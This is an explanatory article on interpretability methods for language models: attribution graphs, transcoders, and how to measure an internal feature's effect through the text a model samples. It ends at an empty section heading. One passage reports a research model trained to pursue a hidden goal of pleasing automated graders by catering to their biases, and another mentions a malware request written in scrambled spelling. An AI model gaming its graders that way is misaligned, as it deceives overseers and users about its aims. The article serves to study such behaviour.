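# Tracing a language model's mechanisms across sampled tokens and long reasoning traces

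## How models write text one token at a time, and what an attribution graph records

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Since 2025, one of its main tools for language models has been the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to one word, or piece of a word, on a particular text. But many current models write pages of working before they answer a question, and they read what they have written as they continue. A cause inside the network can therefore affect the answer indirectly, through a long stretch of text the model wrote earlier. How well researchers can trace that effect depends on how models produce text and what the graphs contain.

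### The sampling loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One run of the network over the text so far, a forward pass, yields a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. Suppose there are three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first token rises to about 87% and the last falls below 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%.

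The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. This procedure is called autoregressive sampling. Only the draws are random, because the same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. Once a token has been added, the model processes it the same way as anything the user typed, even if it had only a one-in-fifty chance of being drawn. To save time, the software usually stores the intermediate results for earlier positions instead of recomputing them. This doesn't change the output, because the results at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position.

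A reasoning model is a language model trained, typically by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of thought before it states an answer. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 are two families with public weights. Reasoning traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the model and the problem. Generating a 5,000-token trace takes 5,000 forward passes and 5,000 draws, each conditioned on all the draws before it.

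### Features, transcoders and the replacement model

Within a forward pass, the network keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called its attention pattern, and uses them to bring over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector through thousands of simple nonlinear units, called neurons, and adding the result back to the stream. A normalisation step rescales the vector along the way.

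A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units for an explanation. The usual account, which *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) repeats, is that models have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few tokens and often match a concept people can name. They find features by training an auxiliary network. One kind, a transcoder, takes an MLP's input and is trained to reproduce its output, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at once. To name a feature, a researcher reads passages on which it is strongly active and looks at which output tokens it promotes.

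Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced the current form of attribution graph, used a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in it reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

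a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

where E_ℓ is an encoder matrix, D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number and strength of active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.

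Letting features write across layers shortens explanations. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer version combined them into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues consider this a risk as well as a convenience, because the original model may actually amplify the concept step by step, in which case the shortened path would misdescribe it.

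Replacing every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction gives a replacement model. It computes attention afresh, as the original does, but each layer receives slightly wrong inputs and the errors accumulate. To study a fixed text, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on that text, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed. At every layer and position, they also add back the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, but only because these corrections guarantee the match. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the corrections are specific to one input, so the equivalence does not hold on other texts.

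### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* uses an acronym example to show how to build an attribution graph. The 18-layer model receives the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues it with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The graph is meant to show what led the model to produce that token.

The graph has four types of node:

- the input tokens, in the form of the vectors that represent them when they enter the network;
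- the active features, with a separate node for each position at which a feature is active;
- the error nodes, one for each layer and position, which hold the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed;
- the logits of the likeliest output tokens.

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t and carries the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The first factor, a_s, is the source feature's activation on this text. The second is a weight that sums every linear path from the source's output to the target's input, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. Input tokens and error nodes have no activation level, so the vector itself replaces a_s. For example, a "Digital" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature would contribute 2 to the later feature's input.

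These routes are linear only because attention patterns and normalisation are frozen. In the original model, changing one feature could alter where a head attends or how normalisation rescales the vector, so effects would not add. With both frozen and transcoders replacing the MLPs, a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its input before the threshold. Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph records what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Researchers have since tried to fill this gap.

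To compute the edges, the software runs one backward pass from each target node, which gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active features grows in proportion to text length, and that the table of node-to-node effects soon becomes too large to handle. In their 2025 survey *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list graphs over thousands of tokens as an open problem.

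Pruning makes the graph readable. The algorithm takes absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix M, it computes

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

whose entries give the total strength of all paths, of any length, between two nodes. It then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. Typically a tenth of the nodes survive and one edge in five hundred. The default setting leaves 55 nodes for a similar prompt about an invented International Advanced Security Group, where a gentler one leaves 236.

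A person still has to interpret what is left. Three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one group because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. After such merging, three main paths remain, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They pass through features that promote each word's first letter in the correct position, then meet in features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Features that respond to being inside an acronym also add to the "DAG" logit. "National" contributes almost nothing, and the suggested reason is that this word mostly works by influencing attention, an effect the graph does not record.

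The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the next step is to test it by intervening on that model. Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of each feature group's activations and measured how the other groups changed. Suppressing "Digital" weakened the features for its initial, and the features that promote "DA" responded to interventions on both "Digital" and "Analytics", as the graph implied. Attention patterns were held fixed in these tests, as they were in the graph, so neither would have shown an effect that runs through changes in attention.

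### How reliable a graph is for one token

The strictest test runs the replacement model without the corrections. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues ran it on passages where the 18-layer model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, a filter meant to remove trivial cases. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on about 50% of them. This is a harsh measure, because one error anywhere along the chain can change the prediction. The graphs themselves come from the local model, which keeps the corrections and represents them as error nodes.

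An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot show the origin of whatever passes through it. Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. The replacement score is the share of influence from input tokens to output that travels only through features. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged across nodes and weighted by their importance. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, against 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Error nodes can obscure much more of a graph than this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal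 came from.

Good scores would not establish that the original model computes in the same way. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the downstream features changed. The influence that the graph assigned to a pair of features had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is decent evidence, but they note that with attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass such a test, so only indirect effects really test the graph. The graph is less reliable for those effects. One layer after a disturbance, the local replacement model and the original respond in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compound over the following layers, more in the size of the response than in its direction. To change an output, they also often had to set features to negative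 multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero had too little effect.

Most newer figures are graph scores. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base with a fixed total number of active features, but without fixing how many each of the model's 36 layers would get. On 100 prompts, filtered to exclude easy tokens, their best version averaged a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, and it left about 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on the much smaller GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Google's public collection *Gemma Scope 2* has transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it has cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion.

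The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still puts next-token agreement at roughly 50% for full replacement. Other studies report higher rates under easier conditions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, but on prompts from the study's own tasks. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a base model fitted with sparse adapters to imitate the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B chose a different top token at only 9.2% to 13.6% of positions. Counting every position inflates agreement because so many tokens are easy to predict. Even without an adapter, the base model agreed with the reasoning model at about 61% of positions.

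A more basic doubt concerns the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared how small changes in the input alter the output of an MLP and of the transcoder that imitates it. For Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two patterns of response was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that agreement came from features that closely copy single neurons. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05, and they tended to come out differently when a transcoder was retrained from another random start. Preliminary evidence from two small models also suggests that the cross-layer links in cross-layer transcoders may not correspond to anything the original model computes.

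Graphs built on transcoders may still describe something real. In the same study, removing the contributions of a set of neuron-like features cut a model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found transcoder features for specific word pairs that no single neuron detected, though they are unsure whether the original model represents them.

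## What an attribution graph leaves out when it takes generated text as given

An attribution graph can be accurate in every detail and still mislead about why a model reached its answer, if the model wrote a long text on the way there. Better transcoders would not help, because the trouble lies in what the graph takes as its starting point. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attribution graph explains the score of one output token, or of a few candidates for the same position, on one fixed text.
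2. Every token in that text, including those the model wrote, enters the graph as an input vector with no causes.
3. The software chose each of the model's own tokens by a random draw from a discrete set, and no gradient runs back through such a draw.
4. So the graph can show why the model favoured this token given this text, but it cannot show why the model wrote this text.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from how the graphs are built. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, no edge can lead into an input token. In a graph for the 900th token of a conversation, the 899 tokens before it are all inputs, including both the user's question and the model's own working. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the method to selected tokens inside reasoning traces and also treats the tokens before them as inputs.

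Premise 3 needs more explanation. One way to make the draw is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, pick a random number, and take the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose "So" covers the line from 0 to 0.8, "Wait" covers the rest, and the number is 0.5. The model writes "So". If a feature becomes slightly more active and the boundary moves to 0.79, the model still writes "So", and the derivative of the chosen word with respect to the feature is zero. Once the boundary passes 0.5 the word changes completely, and at that point there is no derivative. Edge weights in an attribution graph are derivatives multiplied by activations, so they cannot represent a feature's part in the choice. A temperature of zero removes the randomness but leaves the jump. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, list "stochastic", "discrete" and "non-differentiable" among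 the reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret. (The probability of each word does change smoothly with the feature, which is what estimators of the lost effect rely on.)

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that later computation may not use what a chain of thought contains. A token's presence in the text therefore doesn't prove that it affected later computation, but an attribution graph for a later token can help show whether it did.

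### What stays in the graph

The graph still has feature nodes at every earlier position, whether the user or the model wrote the token there. If an attention head at a later position brings in information that a feature added at an earlier position, the graph contains that path.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives an example from a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", features for the possible endings "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. From that position, these features contributed to the last word through attention.

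The graph for "rabbit" takes "like" as an input. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for "like", which showed that the same "rabbit" features had helped produce that word through features that are active before comparisons. The plan therefore influenced the ending both directly, at the last position, and indirectly, by shaping a sentence in which a rabbit would fit. The graph for "rabbit" includes only the direct influence.

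Lindsey and colleagues also ran tests in which the text could change. They injected the "rabbit" feature or an equivalent "green" feature into 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model rewrite the whole line. In 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word, and the model often restructured the sentence to end that way. These tests measure the combined effect of both routes but don't show how much each contributed.

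Pruning probably removes more of the history. Lindsey and colleagues observe that their pruned graphs often have nodes in all layers at the final position but only in the earlier layers at previous positions. Features that promote a particular output token are common in late layers, so a graph for a later word tends to drop the features most directly responsible for an earlier word, unless attention carries their output to a later position.

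Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, which is one of two omissions that are easy to confuse with treating the text as fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph for its answer, "B", led back to a feature on the tokens after "(B)". The graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention. No sampled text came between the question and the answer, so the missing step was inside a single forward pass. Explaining why attention heads attend where they do could supply it.

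Error nodes, like input tokens, have no incoming edges. But their causes are inside the forward pass, and a transcoder that perfectly reconstructed the MLP outputs would leave no error nodes. A graph with perfect transcoders and a full account of attention would still take the text as given.

An attribution graph with frozen attention can miss part of a feature's effect through stored activations as well as all of its effect through the text. A feature may change the activations stored at its own position in a way that alters where later heads attend. The graph leaves out this influence, even though it requires no change in the text.

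### Direct and total effect

The total effect of a feature on an answer is the difference between letting the model write with the feature on and letting it write with the feature off, where everything afterwards may change. The direct effect is the difference that remains when the text stays the same. These are the usual terms of causal mediation analysis, with the text as the mediator. (In an attribution graph, "direct" has another meaning: a single edge with no feature in between.)

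Suppose a feature f is active just before the model starts a new sentence with either "Wait" or "So". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this is the only random draw that matters before the answer, so each word leads to one fixed continuation.

| | Chance of "Wait" | Right answer after "Wait" | Right answer after "So" | Right answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f on | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
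| f off | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The last column weights each outcome by the chance of the word that leads to it:

f on: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65

f off: 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35

The total effect of f on the chance of a right answer is 0.30. Part of this effect runs through the text, because f raises the chance of "Wait" from 0.2 to 0.7. "Wait" raises the chance of a right answer by 0.50 whether f is on or off, so the effect through the text is 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. The remaining 0.05 is the effect through stored activations. Switching f off on a finished trace measures only this 0.05, one-sixth of the total, because the text is already fixed. The chance of a right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.75 if the trace contains "Wait", and from 0.30 to 0.25 if it contains "So".

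The two parts add up to the total effect because the two routes don't interact in this example. Suppose instead that with f off, the answer were right with probability 0.65 after "Wait", rather than 0.75. The total effect would be 0.32, and the part through the text would be 0.25 if measured with f's stored activations in place and 0.20 if measured without them. Both measurements are valid, and the 0.05 difference belongs to the two routes jointly. In a real trace, f's stored activations can also influence thousands of later sampled tokens, in which case some of the apparent direct effect after the first word would run through later text.

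Features rather like f exist. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base version using crosscoders, auxiliary networks that learn one set of features for both models. It found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Intervening on many of them changed the reasoning that followed, which might start again from the beginning, recall prior knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check a result. The probabilities in the table are invented, but a feature of this kind could well have most of its effect through the text.

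### Joining one graph per token

A graph for "Wait" itself would show how f influenced it. The obvious fix is therefore to draw a graph for every token the model generated and join them. Wherever "Wait" is an input to a later graph, the path then continues back into the graph that explains why "Wait" scored well.

Researchers already join attributions in this way for whole tokens, without features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a table in which each generated token has a row recording the influence of every earlier token, then passes influence back along chains of generated tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, sums over paths of every length. Graphs of separate steps are also available for features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) constructs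 a transcoder graph for each step of a reasoning trace.

The difficulty starts where the graph for "Wait" meets the graph for the answer, because the two represent the token differently. In the graph for "Wait", the token is a score, and raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.7 against a single rival means adding about 2.2 to the gap between the two logits. In the graph for the answer, "Wait" is a vector, and its edges give that vector's contribution relative to no vector. Neither quantity measures the 0.50 effect of writing "Wait" instead of "So". The influence formula used in pruning avoids the mismatch by turning edge weights into shares, but those shares don't predict what would happen without f.

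A better conversion rule can't fix this in general. If we change only the outcomes after "So" in the example to match those after "Wait", the answer is right with probability 0.80 after either word when f is on, and 0.75 after either when f is off. The choice of word then doesn't affect accuracy, so f has no effect through the text. But a trace where f was on and the model wrote "Wait" has the same tokens, activations and graphs as before. A joined graph would therefore still contain the path from f through "Wait" to the answer, at the same strength. The two cases differ only in how often the model would have been right after "So", which no graph of the trace with "Wait" contains.

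Real traces probably include both kinds of case. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that many "wait" tokens appear near a jump in the probability of the answer. It calls those before the jump "rethink" tokens, since the model typically uses them to extend or reconsider its reasoning, and those after it "recall" tokens, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Recall tokens probably matter less on average, because the model has already moved towards its answer, but their position alone doesn't prove this.

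Improbable draws cause a different problem. With f off, the model still writes "Wait" in one run out of five. A graph for that "Wait" would show the features that gave it a 20% chance, and a joined graph would attribute the answer to them, even though the features at that position together made "So" four times as likely as "Wait". The graph doesn't represent the randomness of sampling. Improbable draws are unavoidable over a long trace. If the most likely token had a 98% chance at every step, about 100 of 5,000 draws would still pick a different token.

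Another experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows that the same activations can lead to different continuations. Researchers had trained the model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training by catering to their known biases. After an answer about law schools, Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the same point at a temperature of 1. The model urged the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime in 42% of the continuations, and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. Strongly inhibiting the features for the graders' biases cut these rates to 6% and 0%, so the features clearly mattered to both endings. But the activations before the first new word were the same in every run, and which ending a run received depended on the random draws during sampling.

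Changing a sampled word would also have changed the text after it. *Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Replacing "Wait" with "So" moves far from that point. It changes the attention patterns and error corrections at every later position, and the model may go on to write a different argument with different features active. This matters especially at "forking tokens", where the model's probability is split between qualitatively different continuations. *Global CoT Analysis* refers to work on these tokens. A joined graph follows the branch the model took and has no nodes for the others.

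A long chain of graphs would lose detail even about that one branch. In one example graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, only 61% of the influence travelled entirely through features. If every graph in a chain retained that share, five together would retain about 8% and ten less than 1%. This calculation is crude, since influence can skip links in the chain and the losses need not be independent. Still, Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing loses information at each internal step and that the errors compound. They found single graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were no more than about a hundred tokens long.

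Tracing attribution through chains of whole tokens has a related weakness. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues, reports that the intermediate reasoning tokens absorb the attribution, so little of it reaches the original input. It also reports that the computation existing methods need grows with the square of the sequence's length, so a trace ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much.

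### Whether taking the text as given is a fault

A good reply to these points is that the tokens fix every activation in an undisturbed run. Two runs that reach the same text through different random draws are therefore in effectively the same state. The earlier activation of f is also a consequence of the tokens before it. So a graph that takes the text as given leaves out nothing relevant to how the model computes its next token from its current state.

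*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deliberately adopts this narrower question. Its method, AttriCoT, fits a causal model to the results of interventions to measure how each unit of a given trace depended on the units before it. The paper describes resampling as less local, because it brings in other chains of thought, and says it takes a lot of computation. Preferring a local method is reasonable when the goal is to explain the trace itself. For example, a user who wants to know whether the answer on the screen relied on a calculation a few lines earlier doesn't need to know what the model would have written in another run.

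The reply justifies using the graph only for the question it was built to answer. A developer might instead want to know whether f matters to the model's accuracy, perhaps before suppressing it. The developer should expect an effect of 0.30, but a test on finished traces would suggest 0.05. If f had no effect through stored activations, the same test would have shown no effect at all. A feature that is missing from an answer's graph may still have determined much of what the model wrote before the answer.

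An attribution graph does not show what caused the text before its target token, even when the model generated that text. Neither of Anthropic's two papers puts the limit this way. The limitations section of *Circuit Tracing* discusses attention, reconstruction errors, inactive features and several other problems, but not the sampling of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* comes closer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method produces a graph for one output token at a time, while models often reason over sentences or paragraphs in which it is unclear which tokens matter most. That problem concerns which token to explain, and solving it would still leave the earlier text without causes in the graph. The omission matters less for most of their examples, where the target is the first word of a response or comes soon after it. Where they did let the text vary, they measured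 the result by sampling.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) states the objection more openly, describing methods built around a single forward pass as "too fine-grained for autoregressive reasoning models, which consume their own output tokens". The important point here is that the models consume their own output. Coarser units make a trace easier to analyse, but a map of influence between whole sentences in one fixed text would still omit the effect a sentence has by changing what the model writes next, just as a graph of features does. The paper also distinguishes a method that captures a sentence's total effect, by having the model regenerate the text that follows it, from one that aims at direct effects by blocking attention to the sentence.

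## Measuring an internal feature's effect through the text the model goes on to write

To measure a feature's effect through the text, researchers have to make the model write again, because a finished trace doesn't show what it would have written if the feature had been different. The simplest method is to generate many rollouts with and without a change to the feature and compare the outcomes. A gradient of the average outcome could in principle estimate the effects of many features at once, and replaying a trace's own random draws can suggest how that particular trace might have gone.

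### Changing a feature and letting the model write on

Let R be 1 if a rollout ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The total effect of a feature f is

E[R | f on] − E[R | f off]

and averaging n rollouts in each condition estimates it. In the earlier example, where f raises the chance of "Wait" over "So", the two averages are 0.65 and 0.35. With 100 rollouts per condition, the standard error of the difference is √((0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 100), or about 0.07, so an effect of 0.30 would be obvious. An effect of 0.03 would need about a hundred times as many rollouts for the same relative precision.

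In the best-known experiments of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They changed the features for planned words at the line break and had the model rewrite the second line, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. When they suppressed "rabbit" in the carrot poem, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed to fit.

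In their test on 25 random poems, Lindsey and colleagues reported a 70% success rate, counting lines that ended with the injected word even if they no longer rhymed. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One "rabbit" line listed as a success ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

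Injecting a feature shows that it can control the line, but not how much it normally does. The suppression test comes closer to measuring the feature's normal effect, because it removes something the model was already using.

Models also differ in where they store the planned rhyme. In Haiku, steering the planned-word features changed the final word only when the steering was applied at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for the same effect in 14 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They took five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", copied the model's whole internal state at one position from one run to the other, and sampled 20 completions per pair. Copying the state at the line break clearly redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, in 63% of completions at the best layer (95% interval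 48% to 78%). The other large models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though a simple classifier could predict the rhyme from their state at the line break. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and sampling more completions from the same prompts can't make up for that.

Strong steering can disturb a model whatever the chosen features represent, so these tests need controls. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, swapped groups of labelled features in Gemma-2-2B to make it name the capital of a different US state. The new capital appeared in the continuation for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. When they swapped random features instead, matched for number and layer and with the same search for an effective steering strength, the rate was 0.7%. For the first names of painters, swapping the labelled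 features worked in only 18.9% of cases, still well above the rate for random features.

Researchers can run tests like these with *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna and colleagues that can hold features at chosen values while a model generates many tokens. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user has to choose between changing a feature at one position and changing it at every position as the model writes. Changing it at every position measures the feature's influence over the whole trace, so it can't isolate what the feature did at any one position.

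### How much of the effect runs through the text

Regenerating a line measures only the total effect. Researchers can separate the effect through the text from the effect through stored activations by combining each text with each setting of the feature.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen measured how rhyme features affect the couplets written by Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of each of 985 first lines, they multiplied the activations of the line's rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at 7 times their normal strength. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a moderate effect, since even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

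Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the model fill it in. With steering on, the new rhyme was about equally likely after either text. The words the model wrote under steering therefore did not make the new rhyme more likely, and the feature seems to have influenced the last word almost entirely through stored activations. With steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases after the steered text, compared with nearly 100% after the original. The steered words may have moved the model away from the old rhyme, but the second figure is inflated because Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully.

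One study defines forward planning as an internal representation of a future word causing the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before it. Backward planning is an effect through the text, and the study found clearer evidence of it over shorter distances. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had chosen the wrong article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed.

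Some features in the larger models also promoted a specific word shortly before it appeared. When Hanna and Ameisen steered with these features on 100 openings from children's stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on the steering strength. The Haiku experiments suggest that backward planning can extend over a whole line. But the Qwen-3 test measured whether the new words made the planned ending more likely, and a change in the line under steering does not show this by itself.

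All these experiments take a lot of compute when there are many features. Testing each of the 55 nodes in a small pruned graph with 100 rollouts of 5,000 tokens would require generating 27.5 million tokens, not counting the unsteered rollouts.

### Taking a gradient through the average outcome

Although a single random draw has no useful gradient, an average over all possible texts does, because the probabilities behind the draws change smoothly. Let z be the strength of a feature, from 0 for off to 1 for its normal value, and let p_z(x) be the probability that the model then writes the text x. The average outcome is

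J(z) = Σ_x p_z(x) R(x)

If R depends only on the text, then

dJ/dz = Σ_x R(x) · dp_z(x)/dz

Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, this equals

dJ/dz = Σ_x p_z(x) R(x) · d log p_z(x)/dz = E[ R(x) · Σ_t d log p_z(x_t | x_<t)/dz ]

The last step uses the fact that a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The right-hand side is an average over texts the model writes, so researchers can estimate it from rollouts. For each rollout, they compute how a small increase in z would change the log-probability of each token the model sampled, add up these changes, and multiply the sum by the outcome. This is the score-function estimator, known in reinforcement learning as the policy gradient. Many algorithms for training reasoning models use it.

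In the "Wait"/"So" example, let s be the log-odds of "Wait" and p its probability. A small increase in s changes the log-probability of "Wait" at a rate of 1 − p and that of "So" at a rate of −p. With f on, p is 0.7 and the chances of a right answer are 0.8 and 0.3, so the gradient is

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.7) × 0.3 = 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105

This is the rate of change at one point. Switching f on raises the log-odds by about 2.23, and multiplying the two gives 0.23. Starting from the other end, where p is 0.2 and the gradient is 0.08, gives 0.18. Neither is the correct 0.25, because the gradient varies along the way. Integrating it solves this. Since dp/ds = p(1 − p),

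∫ 0.5 · p(1 − p) ds = ∫ 0.5 dp = 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.25

which is the effect through the text.

A proposal for finding circuits behind chains of thought combines integrated gradients with the policy gradient. Integrated gradients, an existing technique, gradually moves all of a network's components between their values on the input of interest and their values on a contrasting input, and averages each component's gradient along the way. The proposal replaces the ordinary gradient with the policy gradient and samples fresh chains of thought at several points along the way. One set of samples would then yield estimates for every neuron, attention head or feature.

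The attributions add up to the change in the average outcome when all the components change together. An individual attribution may differ from the effect of switching off that component alone, so a high score would still need a test with ordinary rollouts. The proposal also involves corrupting each new token as the model writes it, but doesn't specify how, so the right contrasting input for that token is unclear.

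The formula in the proposal also lacks a term. The derivation above assumes that R depends on the feature only through the text. This holds if R records whether the sampled answer is right, because the answer is part of the text. But the proposed loss also compares the altered network's outputs with the original's, and the altered network's outputs change with z even when the text is fixed. By the product rule, the gradient then needs an additional term, E[dR/dz]. In the example, this term would supply the remaining 0.05, the effect through stored activations, and bring the total to 0.30.

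The proposal did not include an implementation, partly because fast text-generation software does not let users blend internal activations in this way, and no one appears to have published one since. The steered generation in *circuit-tracer* might supply some of the rollouts, but computing the gradients would require new code.

One objection is that long chains of thought may be so chaotic that a tiny change in a feature can send the model down an entirely different line of reasoning. The gradient may then be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Sampling can still estimate the average outcome, contrary to the proposer's first reply, which is that there is no good way to estimate it if the system really is chaotic. With a right-or-wrong outcome and 1,000 independent rollouts per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is at most about 0.022, however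 erratic the individual traces are.

The proposer's other reply, that the effects themselves may be orderly even if the gradient estimate is noisy, is more convincing. If so, comparing rollouts with and without a feature might work better. The noise is a problem. In the example, a rollout contributes 0.3 if the model writes "Wait" and answers correctly, −0.7 if it writes "So" and answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. These contributions average 0.105, but their standard deviation is 0.29.

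In a long trace, every token that the feature affects adds its own noise. Suppose f slightly changes the probabilities of 5,000 later tokens, and each contributes a random term with a typical size of 0.05. Their sum typically has a size of about 3.5, compared with 0.46 for the choice between "Wait" and "So". Even after subtracting the average outcome from R, a standard way to reduce the noise, we would need roughly 7,000 rollouts to bring the standard error down to 0.02. These figures are invented, but they show how easily the terms for thousands of unimportant tokens could obscure the one that matters.

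### Replaying the same random draws

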